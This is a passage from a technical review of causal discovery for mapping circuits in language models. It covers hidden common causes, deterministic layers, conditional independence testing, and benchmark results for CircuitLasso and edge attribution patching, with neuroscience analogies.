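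If a researcher records the embeddings and every component at every token position, there are no hidden common causes, because the record contains every component's inputs. If the researcher leaves out the embeddings, the prompt is a hidden common cause of all the components in the first layer.

A complete record of GPT-2 small's components has about 120,000 numbers per token, because each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks outputs 768 numbers. Researchers who want a readable graph therefore choose a subset of the components or replace them with SAE features.

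The result depends on which head the regression omits. Without head B, the estimated effect of a on y is 0.05, which is correct for a graph that contains only a and y, since B merely carries part of A's influence. Without head A, the estimated effect of b on y is −0.04, although the true effect is 1, because A is now a hidden common cause of b and y, as in the theorems about hidden confounding. With 1,000 samples the standard error is 0.03, so the estimate looks precise, and more data would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

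Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits some causes, namely what the residual stream carries past the recorded components and what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They argue that the penalty filters out weak dependencies, whether these come from omitted causes or from small real effects. But a strong omitted cause can produce a strong false arrow, which the penalty keeps, or make a strong real effect look close to zero, so that the penalty removes it.

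Even a small reconstruction error can distort the estimated effects. If the researcher includes both heads, but the recorded value of a contains an independent error with a variance of 0.01, or 1% of a's variance, the regression gives effects of about 0.52 for A and 0.50 for B, half the true values. If the error has a variance of 0.1, the estimates fall to 0.10 and 0.06. Head B responds to the true a, so the part of a missing from the record acts as a hidden common cause of b and y. The errors in the estimates are so large because b and a are almost copies of each other. Without head B, an error of 1% would change the estimate for A by only about 1%.

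#### Averaging over tokens

A prompt has many tokens, so each component produces many values per prompt. Yin and colleagues average these into one number per component for each prompt. Averaging discards information that later components use.

Suppose a component B has the values 1 and 1 at the two tokens of one prompt, and 0 and 2 at the two tokens of another. Its average is 1 in both. A later neuron that fires only when B exceeds 1.5 fires in the second prompt but not in the first. Any earlier component that concentrates B's activation on one token therefore helps predict the neuron, even when B's average is held fixed. A graph inferred from these averages gives that component a direct arrow to the neuron, although it affects the neuron only through B.

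Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, study this problem for climate data, where a variable such as sea surface temperature has a value at every point of a grid. They conclude that the graph of the averages is not guaranteed to match the graph of the original vectors. Other summaries have similar problems. For example, if a researcher keeps only the first principal component of each vector, the direction in which it varies most, any influence between the second components is lost.

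Ninad and colleagues recommend treating each vector as a single variable where possible, though they note that this requires reliable independence tests for high-dimensional data. The approach also doesn't suit neural networks, because whole vectors of activations determine one another exactly.

### Deterministic layers

Most causal discovery methods assume that each variable has its own source of noise, but activations have none. Yin and colleagues point out that running the same prompt through a model twice gives identical activations. All the variation in the data comes from the choice of prompts.

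Deterministic relations create independences that the causal graph doesn't imply. Take the chain X → Y → Z, where Y is an exact function of X. Given X, Y is constant and therefore independent of Z, even though Y directly causes Z. X and Z are also independent given Y, as the graph implies. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses this example to show that PC removes both the edge between Y and Z and the one between X and Z, which leaves Z disconnected from its causes.

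The usual argument that such coincidences have probability zero doesn't apply here. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) says the argument holds for randomly chosen probabilities, but that deterministic variables are common in practice and often break faithfulness.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, found the same problem in real data. They ran PC on census records with five variables: age, sex, occupation, annual income, and that income multiplied by a constant adjustment factor. PC connected the two incomes to each other but not to age, sex or occupation. Once one income is known, the other is fixed, so conditioning on either one made the other appear irrelevant to the remaining three variables.

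#### Whole layers as variables

The problem is even worse for entire layers of a language model than for the chain. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts always produce different hidden states, so one can in principle recover a prompt from its hidden states. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2.

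If the last layer's activations at all positions determine the prompt, then every earlier layer's activations do too. For example, two prompts with the same activations at layer 5 would also have the same activations at the last layer, so they would be the same prompt. Each layer therefore determines all the others, including earlier ones, and any two layers are independent given any third. This pattern is the same whichever layer feeds into which, so exact independence tests on whole layers give no information about the graph.

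A few thousand prompts are too few to condition exactly on hundreds of thousands of numbers, and single features retain much less information than whole layers. The relations in real data are therefore usually nearly deterministic. The two-head example shows what happens as relations get closer to deterministic. The table gives results for different standard deviations of e, the part of b that a doesn't determine.

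| Standard deviation of e | Standard error with 1,000 samples | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | about 720 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | about 71,000 |
| 0.001 | 30 | about 7.1 million |
| 0 | none exists | no number is enough |

In the last row, b is exactly −0.95a and the output is y = 0.05a + u. The data fit equally well if both heads have an effect of 1, if A has an effect of 0.05 and B none, or if B has an effect of −0.053 and A none. The intersection property fails here because the output is independent of each head given the other, but not of the two jointly, so there are two minimal graphs.

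As in the 2003 theorems, no sample size is enough for every row. A researcher could state a sufficient sample size in advance only by assuming a minimum for the standard deviation of e, much like the minimum variance that Spirtes and Zhang assume for each variable given the others. But here the standard error grows as the heads become harder to separate, so the researcher can see the problem in the results. In a linear model with normal noise, the confidence interval stays valid, although it may be too wide to be useful. PC and sparse regression don't report such intervals, so their users would not see the problem.

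#### Methods for deterministic relations

Several methods try to recover causal graphs from partly deterministic data. The simplest approach, from 1996, is to remove all the deterministic variables and infer a graph of the rest. In a fully recorded network, this would leave only the embeddings. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Nafea and colleagues, 2022) reviews later methods that add special tests to PC or restrict its search. These methods can at best recover an equivalence class, and most lack an analysis of what they can identify. Yang and colleagues' own method allows deterministic relations in linear models, but according to Li and colleagues it relies on non-Gaussian data.

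Li and colleagues themselves make no assumption about the form of the relations. They search for the sparsest graph that satisfies the Markov condition, which requires frugality instead of faithfulness. Because an exact search over all graphs is slow, their method, DGES, works in three phases:

1. Find every minimal set of variables connected by an exact relation, such as height, weight and body mass index.
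2. Run a greedy search on all the variables, ignoring any independence that arises only because the conditioning set determines one of the two variables. The resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition but may have too many arrows.
3. Run an exact search on the deterministic variables and their neighbours to remove the extra arrows.

In simulations, DGES and a full exact search were generally more accurate than ordinary greedy search and an adapted version of PC. DGES's running time also grew much more slowly than the exact search's.

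However, the guarantee covers only arrows that involve at least one variable outside the deterministic sets. That variable must also have fewer than m − 1 direct causes or undirected neighbours in any minimal deterministic set of m variables. In the chain X → Y → Z, the set {X, Y} has two members, so Z would have to have no causes in it, but Y causes Z. The wrong graph Y ← X → Z fits the same data with the same number of arrows, so frugality fails along with faithfulness, and no method based on sparsity could do better here.

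In a fully recorded network, every component is part of some exact relation, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the arrows. It could apply to a graph of selected features, which don't determine one another exactly. But Li and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, and selected features usually have some.

### Noise comes from what the record omits

Complete and partial records have opposite problems. The regression in the two-head example works because e gives b some variation of its own. But B's output is a function of its inputs, so e must consist of contributions from unrecorded components rather than random noise. The same is true of u.

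The example assumed that e and u are independent. If an unrecorded component contributes to both, they will be correlated. A correlation of r between them adds 10r to the estimated effect of B and 9.5r to that of A. With r = −0.1, the estimates are 0 for B and 0.05 for A, instead of 1 for both. Even this weak hidden cause makes B appear to have no effect, because e is so small compared with u. The standard error is still about 0.3, so there is no sign of the error in the regression output.

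Recording the component responsible for the correlation would remove the bias, but also part of e. If the researcher keeps recording more of B's inputs, e eventually disappears, and the data can no longer separate b from the inputs that determine it. A good choice of components therefore includes all the common causes, but leaves each component with some input that it doesn't share with the others. Such a choice isn't guaranteed to exist, and in a transformer it may well not, because all later layers take their input from the same residual stream.

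Yin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by claiming only a dependency skeleton. They interpret the residuals as the error of a linear approximation and don't assume that they are independent of the inputs. Such a graph can describe prediction without assumptions about noise or hidden causes, but reading an arrow as "A drives B" requires them.

### Conditioning on many continuous variables

So far the relations have been linear, so a researcher could condition on a variable by adding it to a regression. But the components of a neural network are nonlinear. Robins and colleagues warn that when relations are nonlinear and confounders are continuous, even knowing the order of the variables and measuring every confounder doesn't guarantee uniform consistency, unless one also assumes something like smoothness.

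Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a stronger result. Suppose Z is continuous, and a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution with that independence. Then the test has at most 5% power against any distribution where X and Y are dependent given Z, which is no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

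*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of a normal variable C, and let A and B each be the sum of D and independent noise with variance 1. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and neither appears related to C. But C determines D, so A and B are independent given C. A test that doesn't use the thirtieth digit can't distinguish this case from a real dependence between A and B given C. Shah and Peters showed that for any test and any real dependence, there is a conditionally independent distribution that the test can't distinguish from it, so a test that avoids a false positive on that distribution must also miss the real dependence.

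Computers store activations with far fewer than thirty digits, so this exact construction can't occur in a network. But networks can combine variables in other ways that a simple test also can't detect. Suppose two early features s and t are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and two later components v and w both equal the product st plus independent noise with variance 1. Neither v nor w influences the other, but a linear regression of w on s, t and v gives v a coefficient of 0.5, even though the order is known. Adding st to the regression removes this false arrow from v to w, but the researcher has to know which product to add, and sixty-four features have 2,016 products of two features and over 41,000 of three.

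Yin and colleagues defend their linear model by arguing that a real dependence generally has a nonzero linear coefficient. That may be true, but it doesn't prevent false arrows such as the one from v to w. They also found that a nonlinear version of their method gave nearly the same arrows as the linear one, which is some evidence that such interactions were not a major problem in the networks they studied.

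#### Assumptions that make testing possible

Shah and Peters recommend a test that makes the necessary assumption easier to judge. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the regressions estimate the averages of X and Y given Z accurately enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. For 8,551 sentences and variables with variance 1, two equally accurate regressions would each need a mean squared error well below 0.011. The requirement becomes stricter as the sample grows, so collecting more data without improving the regressions can increase the number of false arrows.

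He and colleagues found that regression errors also explain why kernel-based tests, a popular and more flexible family, so often report false dependences. They proved that these tests would be valid at any sample size if the true averages were known. They also found that choosing the kernel to make the test more sensitive tends to produce more false positives.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that even a pointwise guarantee, like PC's, isn't available in general. If a test's false positive rate eventually falls to 5% or less for each conditionally independent distribution, then for any small ε there is a conditionally dependent distribution that the test detects with a probability of at most 5% + ε, however large the sample. This holds even if all the dependent distributions have smooth densities. PC's pointwise consistency therefore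 requires a restricted family of distributions, such as linear models with normal noise.

Sutherland also found that some tests have a more than 5% chance of detecting any given dependence and, with enough data, will detect any dependence stronger than a threshold chosen in advance. The threshold plays a role similar to λ in strong faithfulness.

Sutherland lists several special cases in which valid and consistent tests do exist. One is a discrete Z, which lets a researcher group the data by the value of Z and test for independence within each group. Activations technically qualify because text is discrete. But two different prompts rarely produce exactly the same activation vector, and a group with a single prompt provides no evidence. Grouping prompts by which SAE features are active gives larger groups, though ten features already allow 1,024 combinations. The strength of an active feature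 still varies within a group and can act as a common cause.

Another special case is when the distribution of X given Z is known. It isn't known for recorded activations, because it depends on how often different kinds of text occur. An experimenter who sets X at random knows it, which is one reason interventions avoid the problem.

The remaining option is to assume that the distributions of X and Y change only gradually with Z. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020), for example, limits how much they can change in proportion to the change in Z. A network's weights limit how quickly a layer's output can change with its complete input. But when only some of the inputs are recorded, the distribution of X given Z also depends on how the omitted inputs vary with the recorded ones, which the weights don't determine. The assumption is also less useful when Z has many dimensions.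 Dividing each of ten variables into three ranges gives 59,049 combinations, so most would contain none of the 8,551 sentences.

### Which impossibility applies where

The table below compares the possible settings. "Without warning" means that the usual standard errors and test results give no sign of the problem.

| What the researcher records | Order | Obstacle | Which effects can be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
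| All common causes | Unknown, or not used by the method | Near-cancellation with an unknown order (Theorem 5) | Large effects, without warning; arrows can also be reversed |
| All common causes, with linear relations and a minimum of separate variation in each component | Known | None | Only small effects, at a sample size known in advance |
| All common causes, with unrestricted nonlinear relations | Known | No valid test has any power (Shah and Peters) | Large effects; false arrows are also possible |
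| Every component | Known | Determinism: no unique minimal graph | Large effects; in a linear regression, wide confidence intervals give a warning |
| Selected features from several layers | Known | Hidden common causes (Theorems 1 and 6) | Large effects, without warning |
| Selected features from a single layer | None exists | Hidden common causes | None, because the features don't influence each other; every arrow is false |

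## Tests on networks whose circuits are known

These obstacles determine which errors are possible, but not how often those errors occur in trained networks. To count errors, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. The circuits that people have worked out by hand in language models don't qualify because they are hypotheses, so if a method's result differs from one, either could be wrong.

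### Building a network around a circuit

A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might compute the fraction of tokens up to each position that are the letter x. One block can mark every x, and an attention head in a later layer can average the marks, so the circuit contains an arrow from the block to the head. A compiled network is certain to implement its program, but it is very unlike a trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features overlap.

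Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train new transformers to follow the compiled ones. They pair each attention head in the program's circuit with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP with the MLP of that layer. The training has three goals:

1. The new network should give the right output.
2. If the researchers replace a component's activation with its value on a different input, and do the same to its partner in the compiled network, the two outputs should match.
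3. If they replace the activation of a component outside the circuit, the output should stay the same.

The last goal is their addition to an earlier training method, which often let components outside the circuit affect the output. The main networks are trained until they meet the second and third goals on all the validation data. The collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit for completing sentences with the right name.

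This comes closest to a direct test, because researchers can check each inferred arrow against a circuit they fixed in advance, in a network trained by gradient descent. The fixed circuits may still contain errors. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with values from other inputs, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

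The known circuit may also omit some of the network's causal links. Training penalises components outside the circuit only for changing the output, so they may still respond to earlier components. An inferred arrow from an earlier component to one that does would be causally correct but count as an error.

### How CircuitLasso infers a graph

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on this benchmark. The method places the recorded activations in a matrix H, sorted by the order of computation, and chooses a matrix of coefficients A to minimise

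‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁, where A[i,j] = 0 unless location i comes before location j.

The objective's two terms work as in NOTEARS, but it needs no constraint against cycles because the fixed order already rules them out. The problem splits into a separate regression for each location. Yin and colleagues point out that, unlike in NOTEARS, differences in variance can't determine the direction of an arrow here.

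They call the linear model a "surrogate" for the network's nonlinear computation and write that "we do not appeal to identifiability theorems", which are proofs that the data determine the right graph. The case for the method therefore rests on how well it performs.

The data for this test are observational, but they aren't a random sample of inputs. The intervention-based methods in the comparison need pairs of prompts, an original and an altered version. CircuitLasso runs the network normally on both versions and treats them as separate observations. The alterations probably make the relevant components vary more, which makes their effects easier to detect.

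### What the penalty requires

A linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty is known as the Lasso, and the conditions under which it selects the right predictors are well understood. Suppose the relations really are linear, and the regression minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Let S be the set of true causes of a component, β their coefficients, s the signs of those coefficients, and Σ the covariance matrix of all earlier components. With unlimited data, the Lasso selects exactly S, with the right signs, if

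|β_j| > λ |(Σ_SS⁻¹ s)_j| for every true cause j, and
|Σ_kS Σ_SS⁻¹ s| < 1 for every other earlier component k.

The first condition is a minimum coefficient size, which serves the same purpose as strong faithfulness. If the causes are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the minimum is λ. With finite data, λ must be about σ√(2 log p / n) to exclude chance correlations, where p is the number of candidate causes, n is the number of prompts and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 prompts and σ = 1, λ is about 0.12.

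Correlated causes can greatly raise the minimum. In the earlier example of two heads that nearly cancel, the regression keeps head B only if λ is below about 0.005, and a λ that small requires over 500,000 prompts when there are 1,000 candidates. The condition is still less demanding than strong faithfulness in one respect, because it applies only once to each true arrow.

The second condition limits how strongly the true causes can be correlated with other components. Suppose y = a + b + u, where a and b are independent with variance 1. Another component, w, is computed before y and also responds to a and b. It has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, but no effect on y.

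The penalty shrinks the coefficients of a and b from 1 to 1 − λ, which leaves λ(a + b) unexplained. The covariance of this remainder with w is 1.2λ. The Lasso adds any predictor whose covariance with the remainder exceeds λ, so it draws a false arrow from w to y for any λ and any amount of data. An ordinary regression would correctly give w a coefficient of zero. If y had ten such causes instead of two, a correlation just above 0.1 with each would be enough to produce the false arrow.

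Yin and colleagues argue that the Lasso still finds the right arrows "up to constants" when the linear model is moderately wrong. But the nonzero coefficients they expect from real dependences may be far below the minimum size the Lasso needs to detect them reliably, just as a faithful distribution may be far from strongly faithful.

### Results on 16 networks

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate version that combines gradients from several points. The table gives averages over the benchmark's 16 main networks. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of false arrows plus missed ones. Precision is the share of reported arrows that are right, and recall is the share of true arrows found.

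| Method | SHD | False arrows | Missed arrows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | undefined | 0 |
| EAP | 3.08 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.514 | 0.299 |
| CircuitLasso | 2.34 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 0.705 | 0.398 |
| EAP-ig | 2.19 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 0.852 | 0.491 |

The first row is a baseline missing from the published comparison, a graph with no arrows. The true graphs have 3.31 arrows on average, so this baseline has an average of 3.31 errors. CircuitLasso makes 29% fewer errors than the baseline, EAP-ig 34% fewer and EAP only 7% fewer. CircuitLasso does no better than the baseline in five of the 16 networks, EAP-ig in three and EAP in seven.

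When CircuitLasso does draw arrows, they are mostly right. Its average precision is lower than that of EAP-ig mainly because Yin and colleagues average over networks and count an empty graph as zero precision. Across all 16 networks combined, CircuitLasso reports about 30 arrows, of which 23 are right, and EAP-ig reports about 35, of which 27 are right, so both have a precision of about 0.76. If a network had six components in sequence, 15 arrows would be possible, and randomly placed arrows would be right about 22% of the time.

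The main weakness is low recall. No method got any of the 16 graphs completely right, even though nine of them have only two arrows. Missed arrows make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, as expected from a penalty that removes weak effects. But they also make up 75% of EAP-ig's errors, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. In nine networks, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each missed exactly one arrow and added none. Such different methods are unlikely to do this so often by coincidence. Some arrows may have effects that are hard to detect on the benchmark's prompts, or the benchmark may count arrows that the networks hardly use.

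#### Cases 13 and 21

In two networks, every method made more errors than an empty graph, which has no arrows. Case 13 has three true arrows, so the empty graph makes three errors. CircuitLasso, EAP and EAP-ig each reported two false arrows and missed all three true ones, making five errors each. Case 21 has eight true arrows, so the empty graph makes eight errors. CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each reported seven arrows, two of them correct, and made 11 errors each. EAP made 13.

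Without these two cases, CircuitLasso averages about 1.5 errors and EAP-ig about 1.4, roughly half the empty graph's 3.0. But there is no good reason to exclude them, because a researcher studying a network with an unknown circuit would not know that it was one of the difficult ones. More prompts might not help, since CircuitLasso's errors in both cases were the same in all three trials.

The error counts don't show whether the methods drew the same false arrows. If they did, the trained networks may not follow their intended circuits exactly, and the methods may have correctly detected connections that the answer key omits. Otherwise, these networks have some property that causes errors in both gradients and regressions. Strong correlations between components could cause such errors in a regression, as in the example with w.

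#### The remaining network and the nonlinear version

Yin and colleagues also tested the network that completes sentences with names. Including it raises CircuitLasso's average SHD to 3.16, which implies about 16 errors on that network alone. EAP-ig made about as many errors there, while EAP, the worst method on the other networks, made about 12.

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso averaged 2.06 errors on the 16 networks, slightly fewer than any other method, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. The linear version's clearest advantage is its speed. It averaged 16 seconds per network, compared with 49 for EAP-ig and 34 for EAP.

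### Parity with intervention-based methods

Yin and colleagues describe their result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy", and say they claim only that the methods are comparable, not that they are statistically equivalent. CircuitLasso and EAP-ig have the same average SHD in 12 of the 16 networks, and CircuitLasso makes more errors in the other four. If the methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight, so 16 networks are too few to tell whether CircuitLasso is slightly worse.

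The comparison shows that, in small networks with every relevant component recorded, a regression on normal runs can find nearly as many arrows as EAP-ig, a good approximation to patching. The theorems alone did not rule out its finding almost none. But EAP-ig finds only half of the true arrows, so a regression that matched it would still miss half of them.

Beating EAP is weaker evidence, because Gupta and colleagues had already found that EAP performs poorly on this benchmark. EAP depends on the networks' gradients, which are very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every test. In the same evaluation, EAP-ig was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, which patches edges directly.

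*MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, gives another reason for caution. It includes one network with a known circuit and measures the probability that a method ranks a random true arrow above a random false one. Guessing should score about 0.5, and the random baseline scored 0.44. EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the replacement values, and two versions of EAP-ig scored 0.71 and 0.81. Information flow routes scored 0.71, although this method makes no interventions and only checks whether one component's output resembles a later component's input.

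Information flow routes, the method without interventions, thus matched one version of EAP-ig on this network, but not on real language models. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's at a range of circuit sizes, so zero is best. When GPT-2 small completed sentences with names, that version of EAP-ig scored 0.03, information flow routes 0.42 and random circuits 0.75. On Llama-3.1 8B, a model about 70 times larger, the scores were 0.01, 0.83 and 0.74, in the same order. These scores measure circuit faithfulness, not the accuracy of individual arrows, but they show that two methods that do equally well on a small known circuit may not do so on a language model.

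Exact patching of every edge scored 0.28 on the known circuit, well below the random baseline. The benchmark paper suggests that too few examples were used because the method is slow, and notes that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. An intervention-based method is therefore not necessarily a reliable standard for judging other methods.

InterpBench also doesn't test how methods handle hidden common causes, the main obstacle for graphs of SAE features, because its networks are small enough to record every component. Gupta and colleagues chose not to test SAEs because the networks have so few features. Each network performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, so a method that fails on it should not be trusted on large models. Passing is much weaker evidence of how a method will do on large models,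 and even a failure may result from a peculiarity of how the networks were trained, as with EAP's small gradients.

### Simulated brains and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long inferred connections from recorded activity, and they often test their methods on simulated circuits whose wiring they know. Most of these circuits have feedback and run continuously in time, so the results apply only partly to transformers.

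Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that several sophisticated methods infer connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but unconnected. They simulated neurons in a ring and varied the strength of all the connections together while keeping their pattern fixed, according to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020). When the connections were strong, the methods made many such errors, even with unlimited data from every neuron.

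False connections appear because the statistical model used to analyse the circuit doesn't match the circuit's true dynamics. A correct model would attribute the correlation between two unconnected neurons to the paths that really link them, but a slightly wrong model leaves part of the correlation unexplained, and fitting it adds a false connection to account for the rest.

This lesson carries over to feedforward networks, because the error doesn't require feedback. Suppose a component a has a standard normal distribution, a later component b equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, and a third component c equals b². A linear regression of c on a and b gives b a coefficient of 2.2 and a a coefficient of −0.30. The nonzero coefficient on a implies a false arrow from a to c, since a affects c only through b. The order is known, every component is recorded and the amount of data is unlimited,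 so the error comes only from assuming that c depends linearly on b.

Das and Fiete suggest reducing such errors by adding strong noise to the circuit or disturbing it severely. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) explains that crudely suppressing the circuit and recording its activity soon afterwards can be enough, without controlling individual neurons. A single pass through a transformer has no equilibrium to disturb, but adding independent noise to its components would also weaken their correlations. The data would then no longer be purely observational.

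#### Conditioning, determinism and timing

Other methods do much better under favourable conditions. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator* (Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method on simulated networks of 50 neurons, each with exactly five inputs. The method adds a source to a neuron's list of inputs only if it helps predict when the neuron fires, given the sources already on the list. It recovered the wiring almost perfectly from 3,000 recorded spikes per neuron when there was little synchrony.

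When the neurons fired more synchronously, the method missed more of the inhibitory connections. An inhibitory neuron then tends to fire together with the neurons that excite its target, which hides its inhibitory effect. Conditioning on the other inputs reveals the effect, given enough data. A standard regression model did much worse under high synchrony. It reported almost half of all possible connections, although only about one in ten existed.

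Shorten and colleagues also removed all randomness from the neurons' external input, which made the networks deterministic. Precision and recall were still around 0.9 with 3,000 spikes, so determinism alone doesn't make inference impossible. But each neuron received its external input at a slightly different rate, which gave it some variation of its own. The components of a transformer may have much less variation of their own. Shorten and colleagues recorded every neuron, and they expect their graphs to match the causal structure only when every neuron is recorded and assumptions such as faithfulness hold.

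Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, managed without recording every neuron. They simulated 1,000 neurons and recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours of simulated time. For the network's two types of neuron, the inferred connection strengths had correlations of 0.86 and 0.99 with the true ones. The method relies on direct connections producing faster responses than indirect paths. At high frequencies ω, the correlation between neurons i and j is approximately

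C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*,

where V_ij is the strength of the direct connection from j to i, C_ii and C_jj describe how each neuron's activity varies on its own, and the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. Longer paths and shared inputs from unrecorded neurons contribute little at these frequencies. The transmission delay also makes it possible to separate the two directions.

This solution to hidden common causes doesn't work for a transformer. By the time layer 20 reads the residual stream, layer 3's direct contribution and its indirect contributions through the layers in between have already been added together, so they can't be told apart by timing.

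*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a simulation of a whole fly brain to show that ordinary regression gives biased results when there are hidden common causes, while a method using random stimulation converges on the true connections. The method converges very slowly because each neuron has so many possible targets, but using the known wiring as a starting assumption makes it orders of magnitude more efficient. A transformer's weights could provide a similar starting assumption.

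#### A good fit with the wrong wiring

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor with 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor without error. One method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, and they applied it to average activity in five regions of the chip. It correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator but falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. For one game, it also missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

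Transformers have a similar problem when researchers average activations over tokens or treat whole layers as single variables. The recordings also covered a narrow range of behaviour, so connections that the chip didn't use while starting these games could not appear in the data. Likewise, a graph inferred from one set of prompts can't include connections that matter only for other prompts.

Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time. Some were necessary for only one of the games, but calling any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because they perform simple operations such as addition. The experiments correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but didn't show what those transistors do.

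Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, tested whether a model that fits recorded activity well also has the right wiring. They simulated two circuits, each with two areas of 250 neurons. In one, signals travelled only from the first area to the second, while the other also had connections back. They tuned both to produce almost identical average activity in normal operation.

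They then trained two kinds of model on the recordings. A generic model fitted new recordings slightly better than one with biological constraints, such as requiring each neuron to either excite all its targets or inhibit them all. But when the researchers stimulated or silenced the second area, the generic model's predictions of how often the first area would respond were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained model.

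Like the biological rules, a transformer's layer order is a useful constraint. It rules out this particular confusion between the two circuits, but it doesn't show which of the remaining forward connections are real.

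## Graphs inferred from language models without a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so researchers who infer a graph from one have to check it indirectly. Most test whether the graph's nodes affect the model's behaviour, whether its arrows make sense to a reader, or whether it fits the data. A graph can pass all three tests even if most of its arrows are wrong.

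### Early graphs of concepts and tokens

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) made an early attempt with an image classifier. They trained autoencoders to extract recognisable concepts from its activations, then built a Bayesian causal model of how these concepts lead to a classification.

In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023), Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov inferred a graph of the tokens in a single text. The output of an attention layer is Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights between tokens and V contains the tokens' values. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is AAᵀ. For example, if the first token attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both, their outputs have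 a correlation of 0.71. Rohekar and colleagues computed partial correlations from this matrix and used them in a constraint-based algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

The paper proves that the true graph is in the equivalence class the algorithm finds, assuming the Markov condition and faithfulness. But the proof also needs the values to be uncorrelated, which the paper justifies by the central limit theorem. The theorem doesn't imply that they are uncorrelated, and tokens with similar meanings probably have similar values. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) extends the method to GPT models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the causal order is known. Both methods produce graphs of the text's tokens and don't show which components of the model process them.

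### Sixty-four features from one layer

Meherab and colleagues (March 2026) inferred graphs whose nodes are internal features of GPT-2 Medium. They trained an autoencoder on layer-12 activations averaged over the tokens of each question, and kept the 64 of its 256 features that were active most often. They then fitted a linear model with a penalty on cycles. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows, which is 11–13% of the maximum for an acyclic graph with 64 nodes.

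The autoencoder computes all its features in parallel from the averaged vector, h, and keeps only the 13 largest, so no feature is an input to another. The features also can't influence one another through different tokens, because GPT-2 computes layer 12 at every token from layer 11, and layer 12's output can only affect later layers. GPT-2 itself never uses the average h in its computation.

An experimenter could remove feature i from h by subtracting its decoder direction, then run the autoencoder again. The other features might change, either because their directions overlap with that of feature i or because removing feature i frees a place among the top 13. But these changes depend only on h and the autoencoder's weights, not on any further computation by GPT-2.

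The dependences between the features can come from common causes in earlier layers, but also from the rule that exactly 13 features are active. Suppose these 13 were chosen at random from the 64 in the graph. The correlation between whether one feature is active and whether another is would be only −0.016, but knowing which of any 63 features are active would determine whether the last one is.

The autoencoder's training objective also penalises correlations between features, so the researchers inferred a graph from correlations that they had trained the autoencoder to reduce. A different penalty could have produced a different graph. The researchers tried to measure the penalty's effect on correlations, but a bug made the result unreliable.

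#### The Causal Fidelity Score

To check their graphs, Meherab and colleagues compared 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. They set each feature to zero and calculated how much the features its arrows point to changed. The Causal Fidelity Score, the average ratio of the two effects, was 5.65 for features chosen with the graph and 1.03 for a random baseline.

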